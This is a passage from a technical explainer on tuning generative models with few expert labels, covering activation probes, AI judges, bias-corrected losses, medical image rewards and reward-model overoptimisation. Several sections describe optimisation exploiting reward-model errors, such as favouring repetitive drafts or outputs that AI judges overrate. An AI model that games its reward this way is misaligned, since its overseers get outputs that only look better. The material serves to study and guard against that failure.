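| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% | −2.8 points |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so propagation clearly helped two models and made no measurable difference to the other three.

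The researchers then gave the direct version more labels. With 1,000 labels, the two versions were about equal, and with 2,500 the direct version did better on all five models. On this dataset, propagation helped about as much as doubling the expert labels, even though it multiplied the number of training pairs by 100. That gain would still be valuable to a project whose experts have no more time.

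### Random labels as a control

Galatolo and Beloucif also trained models on randomly labelled pairs, and the method looks weaker in this comparison. On Anthropic HH, DPO with probe labels led DPO with random labels by 3 to 7 points on four models and trailed by 3 on the smallest, all within the margin of error. Yet the largest probe-trained model beat its own starting version by 71% to 19%, so much of that improvement evidently didn't depend on which answers the probe had marked as better. On the Nectar dataset, where the probes were right 75% to 79% of the time, probe labels led random labels by up to 29 points.

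The researchers recommend IPO, a variant of DPO designed to avoid overfitting, as the method most robust to wrong labels. With IPO, models trained using 500 labels and a probe sometimes beat models trained on all 50,000 original labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, the third dataset, models trained with IPO on probe labels lost to models trained with IPO on random labels in all ten comparisons. IPO probably damaged the models at the settings used, and random labels probably did the least harm because they don't push a model in any consistent direction. A win over a model trained on real labels is weak evidence for the probe's labels if that model also got worse.

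To check the AI judge, four people recruited on campus judged 250 pairs of answers, only about 40 for each of six comparisons. Galatolo and Beloucif report that people and the AI judge favoured the same side in every comparison, but their tables show this for only three of the six. People were evenly split on one comparison where the AI judge narrowly favoured the probe. On the two involving IPO, they preferred the probe-trained model, while the AI judge preferred its rival. None of the four people was a domain expert, so the benefit of propagating expert labels has not yet been tested with experts.

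The gain grew quickly as the probe's training set increased from 100 to 500 labels and slowly after that. DPO also worked better with wrong labels when the researchers used label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certain. Smoothing reduced the smallest model's losses in comparisons with the version trained on all the original labels from 63% to between 33% and 57%, depending on the smoothing strength. Most of the avoided losses became ties rather than wins.

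### Asking a general AI model

A capable AI model can judge outputs without training on expert labels, but it may judge by its own standards. In Galatolo and Beloucif's tests, Qwen 3 14B matched 90% of the labels in Nectar and 71% of those in UltraFeedback, but only 47% of those in Anthropic HH, slightly below chance. GPT-4 produced the labels in Nectar and UltraFeedback, while people produced those in Anthropic HH. Stronger models may well match people better, but a high score on labels from another AI model is not evidence that a model matches experts.

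Preference training may make a model worse at judging answers for unusual groups. The researchers examined conversations in which people from different countries and age groups had picked the answers they liked. In the original version of one small Llama model, the average activations for liked and disliked answers were clearly separate. In the version tuned on mainstream preferences, much of that separation had disappeared. A project that trains a probe should therefore also try it on a version of the model without preference training.

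*Beyond SMILES* (Wijaya, 2026) directly compares an expert with AI judges in drug discovery. Four language models answered questions about small molecules and peptides (short chains of amino acids), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers from 0 (wrong) to 3 (expert-level). A domain expert scored 80 of the 400 answers without knowing which model had written them, and a second AI judge, Claude Opus, scored 40.

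Wijaya measured agreement by weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so scores of 0 and 3 count nine times as much as scores of 2 and 3. Kappa was 0.78 between the two AI judges but only 0.22 between the expert and the first AI judge. When these two disagreed, the AI judge gave the higher score 81% of the time, usually a 3 where the expert gave a 2. The expert thought the answers were broadly right but stated quantities too confidently.

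The two AI judges belong to the same family of models, so their agreement shows that the scoring was consistent but not that it was correct. They were probably lenient in the same way, and checking one against the other would have revealed nothing wrong.

The AI judge might still choose well between two answers despite the low kappa. If it had scored every answer one point higher than the expert did, their scores would have disagreed but their rankings would have matched. Scores bunched near the top of a scale also tend to lower kappa, and the average scores here were between 2.1 and 2.6. With one expert and no repeated scoring, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the expert's own inconsistency.

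Any project that has run a pilot can test an AI judge at almost no cost. It can have the judge label the pairs its experts compared, then check whether the judge agrees with an expert as often as the experts agree with one another. If radiologists agree with one another on 70% of pairs, a judge that agrees with a radiologist on only 55% is a poor substitute for a second radiologist.

### Why more labels do not remove a shared bias

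Suppose a project has 10,000 pairs of draft reports, each with a short and a long version. Radiologists would prefer the short version in 56% of them, but an AI judge prefers it in only 30%. With 100 labels from the AI judge, the estimate of the radiologists' preference would be 30%, with a margin of error of nine points. With all 10,000, it would still be 30%, and the margin would be under one point. The extra labels only make the wrong answer more precise. In general,

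average squared error = bias² + variance / number of labels

and more labels reduce only the second term. Adding other AI judges helps only if their biases differ. If they all prefer long reports, a majority vote among them will too.

A generative model tuned on these labels would learn to write long reports. The bias would also be hard to detect, because an AI judge with the same bias would score those reports highly.

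### Correcting the bias with expert labels

Expert labels can remove the bias if the experts and the AI judge have labelled some of the same items. The corrected estimate is

average AI label over all items + average of (expert label − AI label) over the items both judged

Suppose the developers pick 500 of the 10,000 pairs at random for the radiologists to compare, and the radiologists prefer the short version in 58% of them. The AI judge prefers it in 32% of the same 500 and in 30% of all 10,000. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 30 + (58 − 32) = 56%.

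The radiologists' labels alone would have given an estimate of 58%. The AI labels improve on this by showing that short versions happened to do slightly better in the 500 pairs than in the full set. The AI judge can be badly biased without spoiling the result, because its bias appears in both averages and cancels. Developers can use the same formula to estimate the tuned model's win rate.

How much the AI labels help depends on how closely the judge follows the experts. The noise in the corrected estimate comes mainly from differences between expert and AI labels, so a poor judge can make the estimate worse. Developers can protect against this by multiplying every AI label in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1. The estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, and a weight of 0 leaves only the expert labels.

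For a project with 500 expert labels and a very large number of AI labels, the table shows how many expert labels alone would give the same precision. The numbers apply when the experts and the AI judge each split their choices evenly between the two versions. In that case, the best weight is the kappa between the experts and the judge.

| AI judge matches experts | Value of 500 expert labels, full weight | Value of 500 expert labels, best weight |
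|---|---|---|
| 60% | 313 | 521 |
| 70% | 417 | 595 |
| 80% | 625 | 781 |
| 90% | 1,250 | 1,389 |

Giving an AI judge's labels full weight is worse than using no AI judge if the judge agrees with the experts less than 75% of the time. Even at the best weight, a judge that agrees with them 70% of the time makes 500 expert labels only about as useful as 600 would be without it. In a field where experts agree with one another on 70% of pairs, an AI judge is unlikely to agree with them much more often than that, so the correction is more useful for safety than for saving labels.

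### DeDPO

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, applied this correction to tuning. They worked with image generators, for which the DPO loss compares how well the tuned and base models remove noise from each image. If ℓ is the DPO loss on a pair with a given label, the corrected loss is

average of ℓ(AI label) over all pairs + average of [ℓ(expert label) − ℓ(AI label)] over the expert-labelled pairs

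On average, this equals the loss the developers would have got if people had labelled every pair, however wrong the AI labels are. Two conditions have to hold:

- The expert-labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. If the developers used active selection to choose them, the AI judge's errors on those pairs may not represent its errors elsewhere.
- The AI judge has not trained on those expert labels. A labeller that has memorised them will agree with the experts on those pairs, and the correction will shrink towards zero while the errors on the other pairs remain.

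The second condition rules out adding the correction to the activation probe, because the probe trains on all the expert labels. The developers could train the probe on half of the labels and use the other half for the correction, but Pham and colleagues warn that with few labels this makes both the labeller and the tuned model significantly worse. Rotating the split wastes fewer labels. Each of five probes trains on a different four-fifths of the labels, and the remaining fifth supplies that probe's correction.

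Pham and colleagues also show that the correction changes a pair's label only when the AI judge and the expert disagree. The loss then replaces the usual label of 1 or 0 with a more extreme number. When experts have labelled a quarter of the pairs, a label that should be 1 becomes 4, and one that should be 0 becomes −3. The first update on such a pair is seven times as strong as usual.

With a label outside the range from 0 to 1, such as 4, the loss on a pair can keep falling without limit as the model becomes more certain, whereas the ordinary loss never falls below zero. A model that memorises the few corrected pairs could therefore move far from the base model, so developers who use this loss should limit training.

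### What the correction gained

In the main experiment, Pham and colleagues used 1,250 pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that can judge images. The model's labels matched people's on slightly over 80% of held-out pairs. The researchers scored the tuned generators with PickScore, a model trained on a large collection of human preferences between images. The table shows the results for two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

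| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, 1,250 human labels did as well as 5,000. Uncorrected AI labels made the smaller generator slightly worse and barely helped the larger one. On a second dataset, neither the correction nor quadrupling the number of human labels made much difference.

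The researchers also kept the number of human labels at about 1,200 while increasing the AI labels from 3,800 to 98,800. Without the correction, the smaller generator's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,800 AI labels and then fell to 21.69. With it, the score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The correction kept the extra 95,000 AI labels from doing harm, but they brought no lasting gain. The shared-bias argument predicts the fall without the correction. The flat scores with the correction also make sense, because its noise depends on the number of human labels, which did not change.

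A test with a much worse labeller casts some doubt on the explanation. CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, agreed with people only about 50% of the time, so its labels were close to random. On SDXL, corrected CLIP labels gave a score of 22.57, the same as the human labels alone, as we would expect if the CLIP labels contributed nothing. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5 they gave 21.90, almost as high as the score with the far more accurate Qwen labels. Information in the CLIP labels can't explain that gain. The stronger updates on some human-labelled pairs may have helped, or the extra pairs may have stopped the generator from overfitting to the original 1,250.

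Only AI models judged the tuned generators' images in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared SDXL images for 200 prompts and chose the corrected version over the one trained on 5,000 human labels, by about 57% to 30%. PickScore had scored the two versions equally. One possible reason for the difference is that training on AI labels makes images score better with AI judges. If so, the Gemini result would be a warning rather than a success. The human labels also came from general raters, so the experiment doesn't show how the correction would perform with a few hundred labels from pathologists.

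### AI-written checklists in place of expert labels

Some projects leave experts out of the training altogether. *CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) tuned an image generator to produce chest X-rays, skin photographs, breast-tissue slides and retinal images. It used between 454 and 3,100 real images of each kind with a known diagnosis. A language model wrote a description of each real image and a checklist for each diagnosis. For an enlarged heart, the checklist includes a heart shadow wider than half the rib cage.

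A second AI model, MedSigLIP, then scored the generated images. It can place images and text on a common scale of similarity, so it can measure how well an image fits a piece of text. The reward was the average of four scores:

- similarity to the description
- similarity to the checklist
- how confidently a classifier identified the intended diagnosis
- similarity to the real image behind the description

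Because these scores are differentiable, the researchers could adjust the generator directly to raise them, without using comparisons or reinforcement learning.

Two physicians ranked the methods' images for 100 chest X-ray cases without knowing which method had produced each image, and put CRAFT first in 67% of cases. No physician judged the other three image types (skin, breast tissue and retinal). For those, the evidence consists of scores from AI models and the accuracy of classifiers trained on a mixture of real and generated images. On breast tissue, classifiers trained with CRAFT's images were 83.8% accurate, compared with 79.5% for the best alternative. On each of the other three types, CRAFT's advantage was one point or less. It was 0.4 points on chest X-rays, where the physicians clearly preferred CRAFT, or about two more correct answers on 495 test images.

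CRAFT's generated skin images had a checklist similarity of 0.158, while real photographs of the same conditions scored 0.135. If generated images can match the checklist better than real photographs do, the score isn't measuring clinical correctness alone, and raising it further may make the images less realistic. Chung and colleagues describe their overall score as a proxy that can't replace expert review.

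They also tested DPO on 1,024 pairs for each image type, with MedGemma, a medical AI model, choosing the better image in each pair. For all four types, DPO did worse on the researchers' overall score than ordinary fine-tuning on real images. That score favours CRAFT because it averages the four qualities that CRAFT optimises, although a different model computes it. There is no obvious reason, however, that it would favour ordinary fine-tuning over DPO. The generator apparently learned little from MedGemma's choices, perhaps because both images in a pair came from the same generator with different random seeds and were too similar.

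Neither CRAFT nor DPO caused a serious loss of variety. On chest X-rays, the measured visual difference between images generated from the same prompt was 0.51 for CRAFT and 0.53 for DPO, compared with 0.47 for ordinary fine-tuning. In the bone-marrow study, the images were much less varied when an automatic signal replaced the pathologist's labels, which is still the most direct evidence of what a project loses by leaving out the expert.

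### Letting an AI model find the faulty reports

AI labels are easier to trust when the judge can check an output against a reference. *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a physician's brief spoken notes, such as "liver cyst, 1.2 by 1.1", into a full report. Senior physicians selected 377 existing reports and dictated the notes that would have led to each. A language model trained on these examples wrote notes for 30,000 other reports, and a second model was trained to expand the notes back into reports.

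An AI evaluator compared each new report with the notes and the original report, and scored it from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy and completeness. The researchers discarded reports that scored too low on any quality, which left 21,540 training examples. They also used the evaluator to build 1,804 preference pairs, each with a good and a faulty report for the same notes, and tuned the system on them with DPO. The faults included wrong measurements and reasoning errors.

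Checking a report against the notes is much easier than judging which of two reports a radiologist would rather sign. If the notes give a size of 1.2 by 1.1 and the report gives 2.1 by 1.1, the report is wrong regardless of anyone's preferences. The evaluator's own preferences have more influence on judgments of qualities such as clarity and conciseness, where radiologists and oncologists can differ.

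Three ultrasound specialists compared the system's reports with the physicians' originals without knowing which was which. They judged 72% of the system's reports equivalent and preferred another 12%, so they considered the remaining 16% worse. They discussed each case until they agreed, so the results don't show how often they would have disagreed working alone. The comparison tested the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the 1,804 AI-labelled pairs contributed to the 84% of reports judged equivalent or better.

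## How far to optimise against a reward model trained on few labels

Developers have to decide how hard to optimise against a reward model. A model trained on a few hundred labels makes many mistakes, and optimisation tends to favour outputs that it wrongly scores highly. Light optimisation gives up some of the gain that the labels could support, while heavy optimisation can make the outputs worse than the base model's.

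### How selection finds the errors

Suppose the true quality of a generator's draft reports, as the experts would judge it, follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores each draft as its true quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. This reward model would pick the better of two drafts 75% of the time, which is good for one trained on few labels.

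If the developers draw 16 drafts and keep the one with the highest score, its score averages 2.5 but its true quality averages only 1.25. The rest of the score is error. A draft comes top partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. In general,

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the standard deviation of the error rises to 2, the reward model picks the better draft about 65% of the time, and quality makes up only a fifth of the winning score.

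Errors of this kind make optimisation less effective, but drawing more drafts still improves quality. Quality falls only if the reward model gives very high scores to some bad outputs. Suppose one draft in 200 repeats a paragraph many times. Because longer reports are usually better, the reward model has learned to score them highly, and it gives this draft a 10, although its true quality is −3. Best-of-N picks a repetitive draft whenever one is drawn, which happens 2% of the time with 4 drafts and 72% with 256. The table shows the average true quality of the chosen draft.

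| Drafts drawn | Perfect reward model | 65% accuracy | 75% accuracy | 75% accuracy, with rare repetitive drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.05 | 1.66 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.26 | 2.00 | −1.61 |

In the last column, quality peaks at about 16 drafts and then falls below the base model's average, which is close to zero, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Small label sets make this outcome more likely because they can miss rare faults. With 100 comparisons, the experts would see 200 drafts, and there is a 37% chance that none would be repetitive.

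### The rise and fall in simulated experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Doing so with people would have required a huge number of labels, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

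The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-N: d × (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β·ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setting. Broadly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

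The best-of-N formula is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/(2β). Stopping at half that distance, which is a quarter of the divergence at the peak, gives 75% of the maximum gain. At twice the distance, or four times the divergence, the gain is zero. If the peak were at N = 16, for example, best-of-3 would give about three-quarters of the maximum gain, while at about N = 4,200 the outputs would be no better than the base model's. When developers don't know where the peak is, stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late.

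One of the study's examples, a question asking what is full of holes but still holds water, shows how this happens. Out of 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold reward model gave that answer 0.48. Out of 100, the small model scored a description of a tornado highest, and the gold score was −0.34. But out of 30,000, its top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. A gold reward model is also an imperfect substitute for a person.

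Independent errors alone can't explain the fall, because if they were the only errors, quality would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers it trained on, and then apply that rule to extremely long ones.

Reinforcement learning took much more divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A divergence limit that suits best-of-N therefore can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which quality peaked.

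### The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons

In the same experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were only slightly better than chance, regardless of model size. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, compared with 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after training on 8,000. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and didn't improve the optimised outputs, so the problem was too few distinct examples rather than too little training.

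The threshold for beating chance is probably specific to that setup, so it may not apply to a project with 500 expert labels. The reward models came from the GPT-3 series and had to judge answers to a very broad range of instructions. Gao and colleagues also report that larger reward models need just as many labels to beat chance, but they warn that some of their other findings contradicted this. More recently, Galatolo and Beloucif's activation probes did better than chance with only 500 labels.

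The warning still matters, because optimising against a reward model that is close to chance mostly selects errors. The researchers also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training data. A team should therefore check held-out loss before optimising. If the loss is close to 0.693, no choice of N or penalty will produce much improvement.

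### An upper limit set by the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found that more labels led to better results but did not find a clear formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model of the problem. They assume a large collection of possible outputs whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each independent of the others. Each prompt makes some of these outputs suitable as answers, and p is the probability that any given output is suitable. A judge has compared M pairs, chosen without knowing their quality. If tuning may use a divergence of at most K nats, the average gain over the base model can't exceed

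σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is small, the generator isn't allowed to move far enough to use all the labels. Once K is large enough that the number of labels becomes the limit, further divergence can't help.

In this model, p determines how far labels carry over from one prompt to another. It is the share of labelled outputs that could also answer a new prompt. If all of them could, p is 1 and every label is useful. If only one in 100 could, p is 0.01. Real reward models also generalise to outputs that nobody has labelled, which the simplified model doesn't allow, so p is best treated as a rough measure of how much the labels reveal about a new case.

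The proof has two parts, one for each term. For the divergence limit, it uses a standard inequality that relates the averages of a quantity under two distributions. Applied to the gain, it says that for any positive number t,

t × gain ≤ K + ln(average of e^(t × (quality − mean)) under the base model)

The base model chooses without information about quality, so for a bell curve the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

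gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, √(2K)/σ. The result is σ√(2K).

For the label limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. The labels give no information about any other output, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. Only about 2pM of the labelled outputs suit the current prompt, and no method can do better than picking the best of them. The same kind of argument shows that the average gain from picking the best is at most

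ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier bound with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the smallest value is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The argument holds whether the labels are perfect or contain the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that one procedure gets reasonably close to this limit. It picks about √(2M) outputs and compares every pair, which reveals their ranking. The achievable gain then grows as √min{K, ln(p√(2M))}. Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so for large budgets the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2.

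### What the limit means for 500 labels

The table shows the highest possible gain when the divergence budget is large enough for the labels to be the only limit.

| Comparisons | p = 1 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.7σ | 3.0σ | 2.2σ |
| 5,000 | 4.3σ | 3.7σ | 3.0σ |
| 50,000 | 4.8σ | 4.3σ | 3.7σ |

When p is 1, collecting a hundred times as many labels raises the limit by only 29%, so small projects can get most of the possible gain with a few hundred labels. Making p ten times larger has the same effect as collecting ten times as many labels. A project can increase p by narrowing its task, for instance by tuning only on chest CT reports instead of reports on every kind of scan.

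Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget, K, that grows with ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. If K is set equal to ln(pM) and M is 500, the budget is 3.9 nats when p is 0.1, which corresponds to best-of-N with N of about 135. The budget falls to 1.6 nats, or N of about 12, when p is 0.01. When p is 1, N could be about 1,360.

A project therefore can't use the theory to choose N, because nobody knows p in practice. Even for a known p, the theory shows how the budget grows but not its exact size. When p is 0.1, the term from the upper limit, ln(1 + 2pM), would allow N of about 270, while the term from the achievable gain, ln(p√(2M)), would allow only about 7. The proof that this gain is achievable also requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which with 500 comparisons means p of at least 0.13. Only the upper limit therefore holds for the two smaller values of p in the table.

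The theory doesn't describe overoptimisation directly. To show what is achievable, the proof uses an ideal reward model that scores each output by the output's expected quality given all the labels. Optimising harder against that model stops helping at some point but never does harm. A real reward model can overrate bad outputs, so quality may peak well before the budget that the formula suggests.

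### Testing the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with M in a larger version of the earlier simulation. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. For each of 1,000 varied prompts, they generated 600 answers and formed 300 pairs. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

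They then fitted several formulas to the results from ten training-set sizes. The table shows R², the share of variation each formula explains, for the smallest reward model with noiseless labels.

| Gain assumed to grow with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The predicted formula also fitted the larger reward models well, with an R² of at least 0.970. It still worked when the researchers reweighted the answers exponentially by score, which approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

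In another version, the gold reward model's labels were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, so 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. That is nearly twice the error rate of experts who agree on 70% of pairs, which is about 18%. The formula still fitted well, with an R² between 0.947 and 0.963.

These results are good evidence that each additional label helps much less than the one before. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because √(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart over this range. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted the noisy results slightly better, but with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger reward models.

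The experiment also differs from an expert project in several ways:

- No people judged any outputs, and the researchers used the gold reward model to find the best N. A real project could do this only by spending expert labels.
- The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a generator.
- The smallest training set had 600 comparisons, all from just two prompts. A project would normally spread 600 labels over many more prompts, which might give better results. Each increase in M also added prompts, so the curve shows the combined effect of more labels and more variety.

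The true scores for the four prompts the researchers examined had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, so they weren't bell-shaped. This suggests that the theoretical limit is somewhat optimistic.

### Small N and early stopping

The simplest safeguard is to optimise less. For a project with a few hundred labels, N between 4 and 16 seems sensible because it keeps the divergence below 1.9 nats, close to the budget for p = 0.01, the more cautious of the values above. If the reward model's errors are independent of quality, best-of-16 still gives 75% of the gain from best-of-64, with a quarter of the computing.

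Reward-weighted fine-tuning, which Sun and colleagues used with the pathologist's labels, is a similarly gentle form of optimisation.

With reinforcement learning, developers have to limit the divergence themselves, by adding a KL penalty or stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score reached at any given divergence. It also let the reward model's own score rise further, which made the results look better than they were. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

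A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also lower the quality of the output. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation with a single reward model, and this reduced the final quality considerably. That value doesn't transfer to other projects, because the right coefficient depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

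Early stopping can't rely on the reward model's score, which normally keeps rising. The Novartis chemists' team stopped when scores approached the edge of the range in their training data. Developers can also save several versions of the generator during training and choose an early one if they have no time to compare them. DPO needs a stopping point too. Aouad and colleagues cite later work that found the same rise and fall with DPO, and the collapses in repeated rounds of DPO show how bad the result can be.

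### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and be cautious about outputs that get conflicting scores. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same labels, changing only the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

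Suppose five reward models score two draft reports as follows.

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Draft B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

The average favours draft B because one reward model overrates it badly. Both of the cautious methods favour draft A.

The researchers tested these methods with a gold reward model and deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong. With best-of-N, the average showed some overoptimisation, but neither cautious method did, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Combining reward models improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single one. The gain is this large partly because N was extreme, which is where a single reward model does most damage. At N = 16, the advantage would probably be much smaller.

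In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient twenty times as large. Four or five reward models were enough. However, the main experiments used 46,000 prompts for reward-model training, far more than an expert project would have.

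Eisenstein and colleagues tested the idea with human preference data and were less optimistic. During reinforcement learning, their reward models increasingly differed in how they ranked the generator's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Combining five reward models worked better than using one, and worked best when each came from a separate pretraining run. When all five came from the same run, they shared too many errors.

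Even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors, which no method of combining them could remove. Summaries became too short when the model was tuned for factual accuracy and too long when it was tuned for general quality. Assistants tuned to be helpful overused a few standard answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score worked less well than taking the average, the median or the average minus the standard deviation, whereas it had worked well for Coste and colleagues. A penalty for disagreement between the reward models is therefore the safer choice, as it did well in both studies.

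Before combining scores from reward models trained on comparisons, developers need to give the models the same zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so one model may give an output 0 where an equivalent model gives it 3, and picking the lowest score across models would then be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

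Expert projects rarely have the resources to pretrain models, but they can build reward models on different publicly available ones. This should provide some of the same variety, although these studies didn't test it. Other methods need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three scoring layers and reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each reward model its own small set of added weights worked better than giving each its own final layer.

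With few labels, a more basic problem is that the reward models can share a bias, because they all learn from the same experts and outputs. Training each model on different labels would reveal some of this bias but leave each with less data. Coste and colleagues found that training on part of the data gave worse results, even though their dataset was much larger.

### Being pessimistic about rare outputs

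A cautious rule can also work with a single reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value, and that part of the loss from an inaccurate reward model is unavoidable. If C measures how rare the desired outputs are and ε is the typical size of the reward model's error on the base model's outputs, then in the worst case any method falls short of the ideal by at least

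¼ × √C × ε

If 1% of the base model's outputs are good, and the ideal model generates only those, C is 100. With a reward model error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be at least 0.25, however the developers use the scores. If one output in 1,000 is good, this minimum rises to 0.79. A poor reward model therefore does less harm when the base model generates good outputs more often.

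Their alternative to best-of-N replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. If tuning makes the model generate only the top-scoring 1% of outputs, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. For the top 0.1%, KL rises to 6.9 but chi-squared rises to 999. The method draws N outputs and randomly accepts one, with probabilities that reflect this penalty, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

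Huang and colleagues proved that the pessimistic method's performance doesn't degrade as N increases. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method kept its gains. But developers have to choose the strength of the penalty, and with few expert labels they have little data to base that choice on. Mathematics problems also have answers that can be checked, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles preferences. For a small project, keeping N low is an easier way to get much of the same protection.

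### Fresh labels between rounds

All these safeguards limit the damage from the reward model's errors, but new expert labels can correct the errors themselves. Once tuning has shifted the generator's outputs, the experts label a batch of new outputs, the developers retrain the reward model, and tuning continues. If the generator has started to repeat paragraphs, the experts see the repetition in the new batch and can mark it down.

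Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If the generator covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels before each, the gain becomes

d × (α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

The extra gain from using k rounds instead of one is β × d × ln k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount. The extra rounds reduce the damage from unfamiliar outputs but don't recover what is lost to random error.

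This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which requires each new reward model to be as good as the first. A project that divides 600 labels into three batches of 200 would start with a much worse reward model than one that used all 600 at once. Keeping the old labels when retraining helps, but if the first reward model is close to chance, the first round of tuning will achieve little. With a small budget, it makes more sense to use most of the training labels in the first round and save the rest for a second than to plan many rounds.

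### A warning sign that needs no expert

Developers can also check for overoptimisation by comparing two reward models. If the two give similar scores to the base model's outputs but different scores to the tuned model's, the tuned model is probably producing outputs whose scores the labels no longer determine.

In *PairIT*, Lawrence, Vani and colleagues (2026) report such a pattern in drug discovery. They trained a generator to make small changes to a molecule that improve a chosen property, such as blocking an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease. They judged the results with two property predictors, a random forest and a neural model called MiniMol, both trained on the same small datasets of 414 to 1,420 molecules per property. The table shows the correlation between the two models' predictions.

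| Property | Benchmark molecules | Generated molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the enzyme BACE | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Crosses the blood-brain barrier | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Acts against HIV | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Blocks the heart channel hERG | 0.78 | 0.60 |

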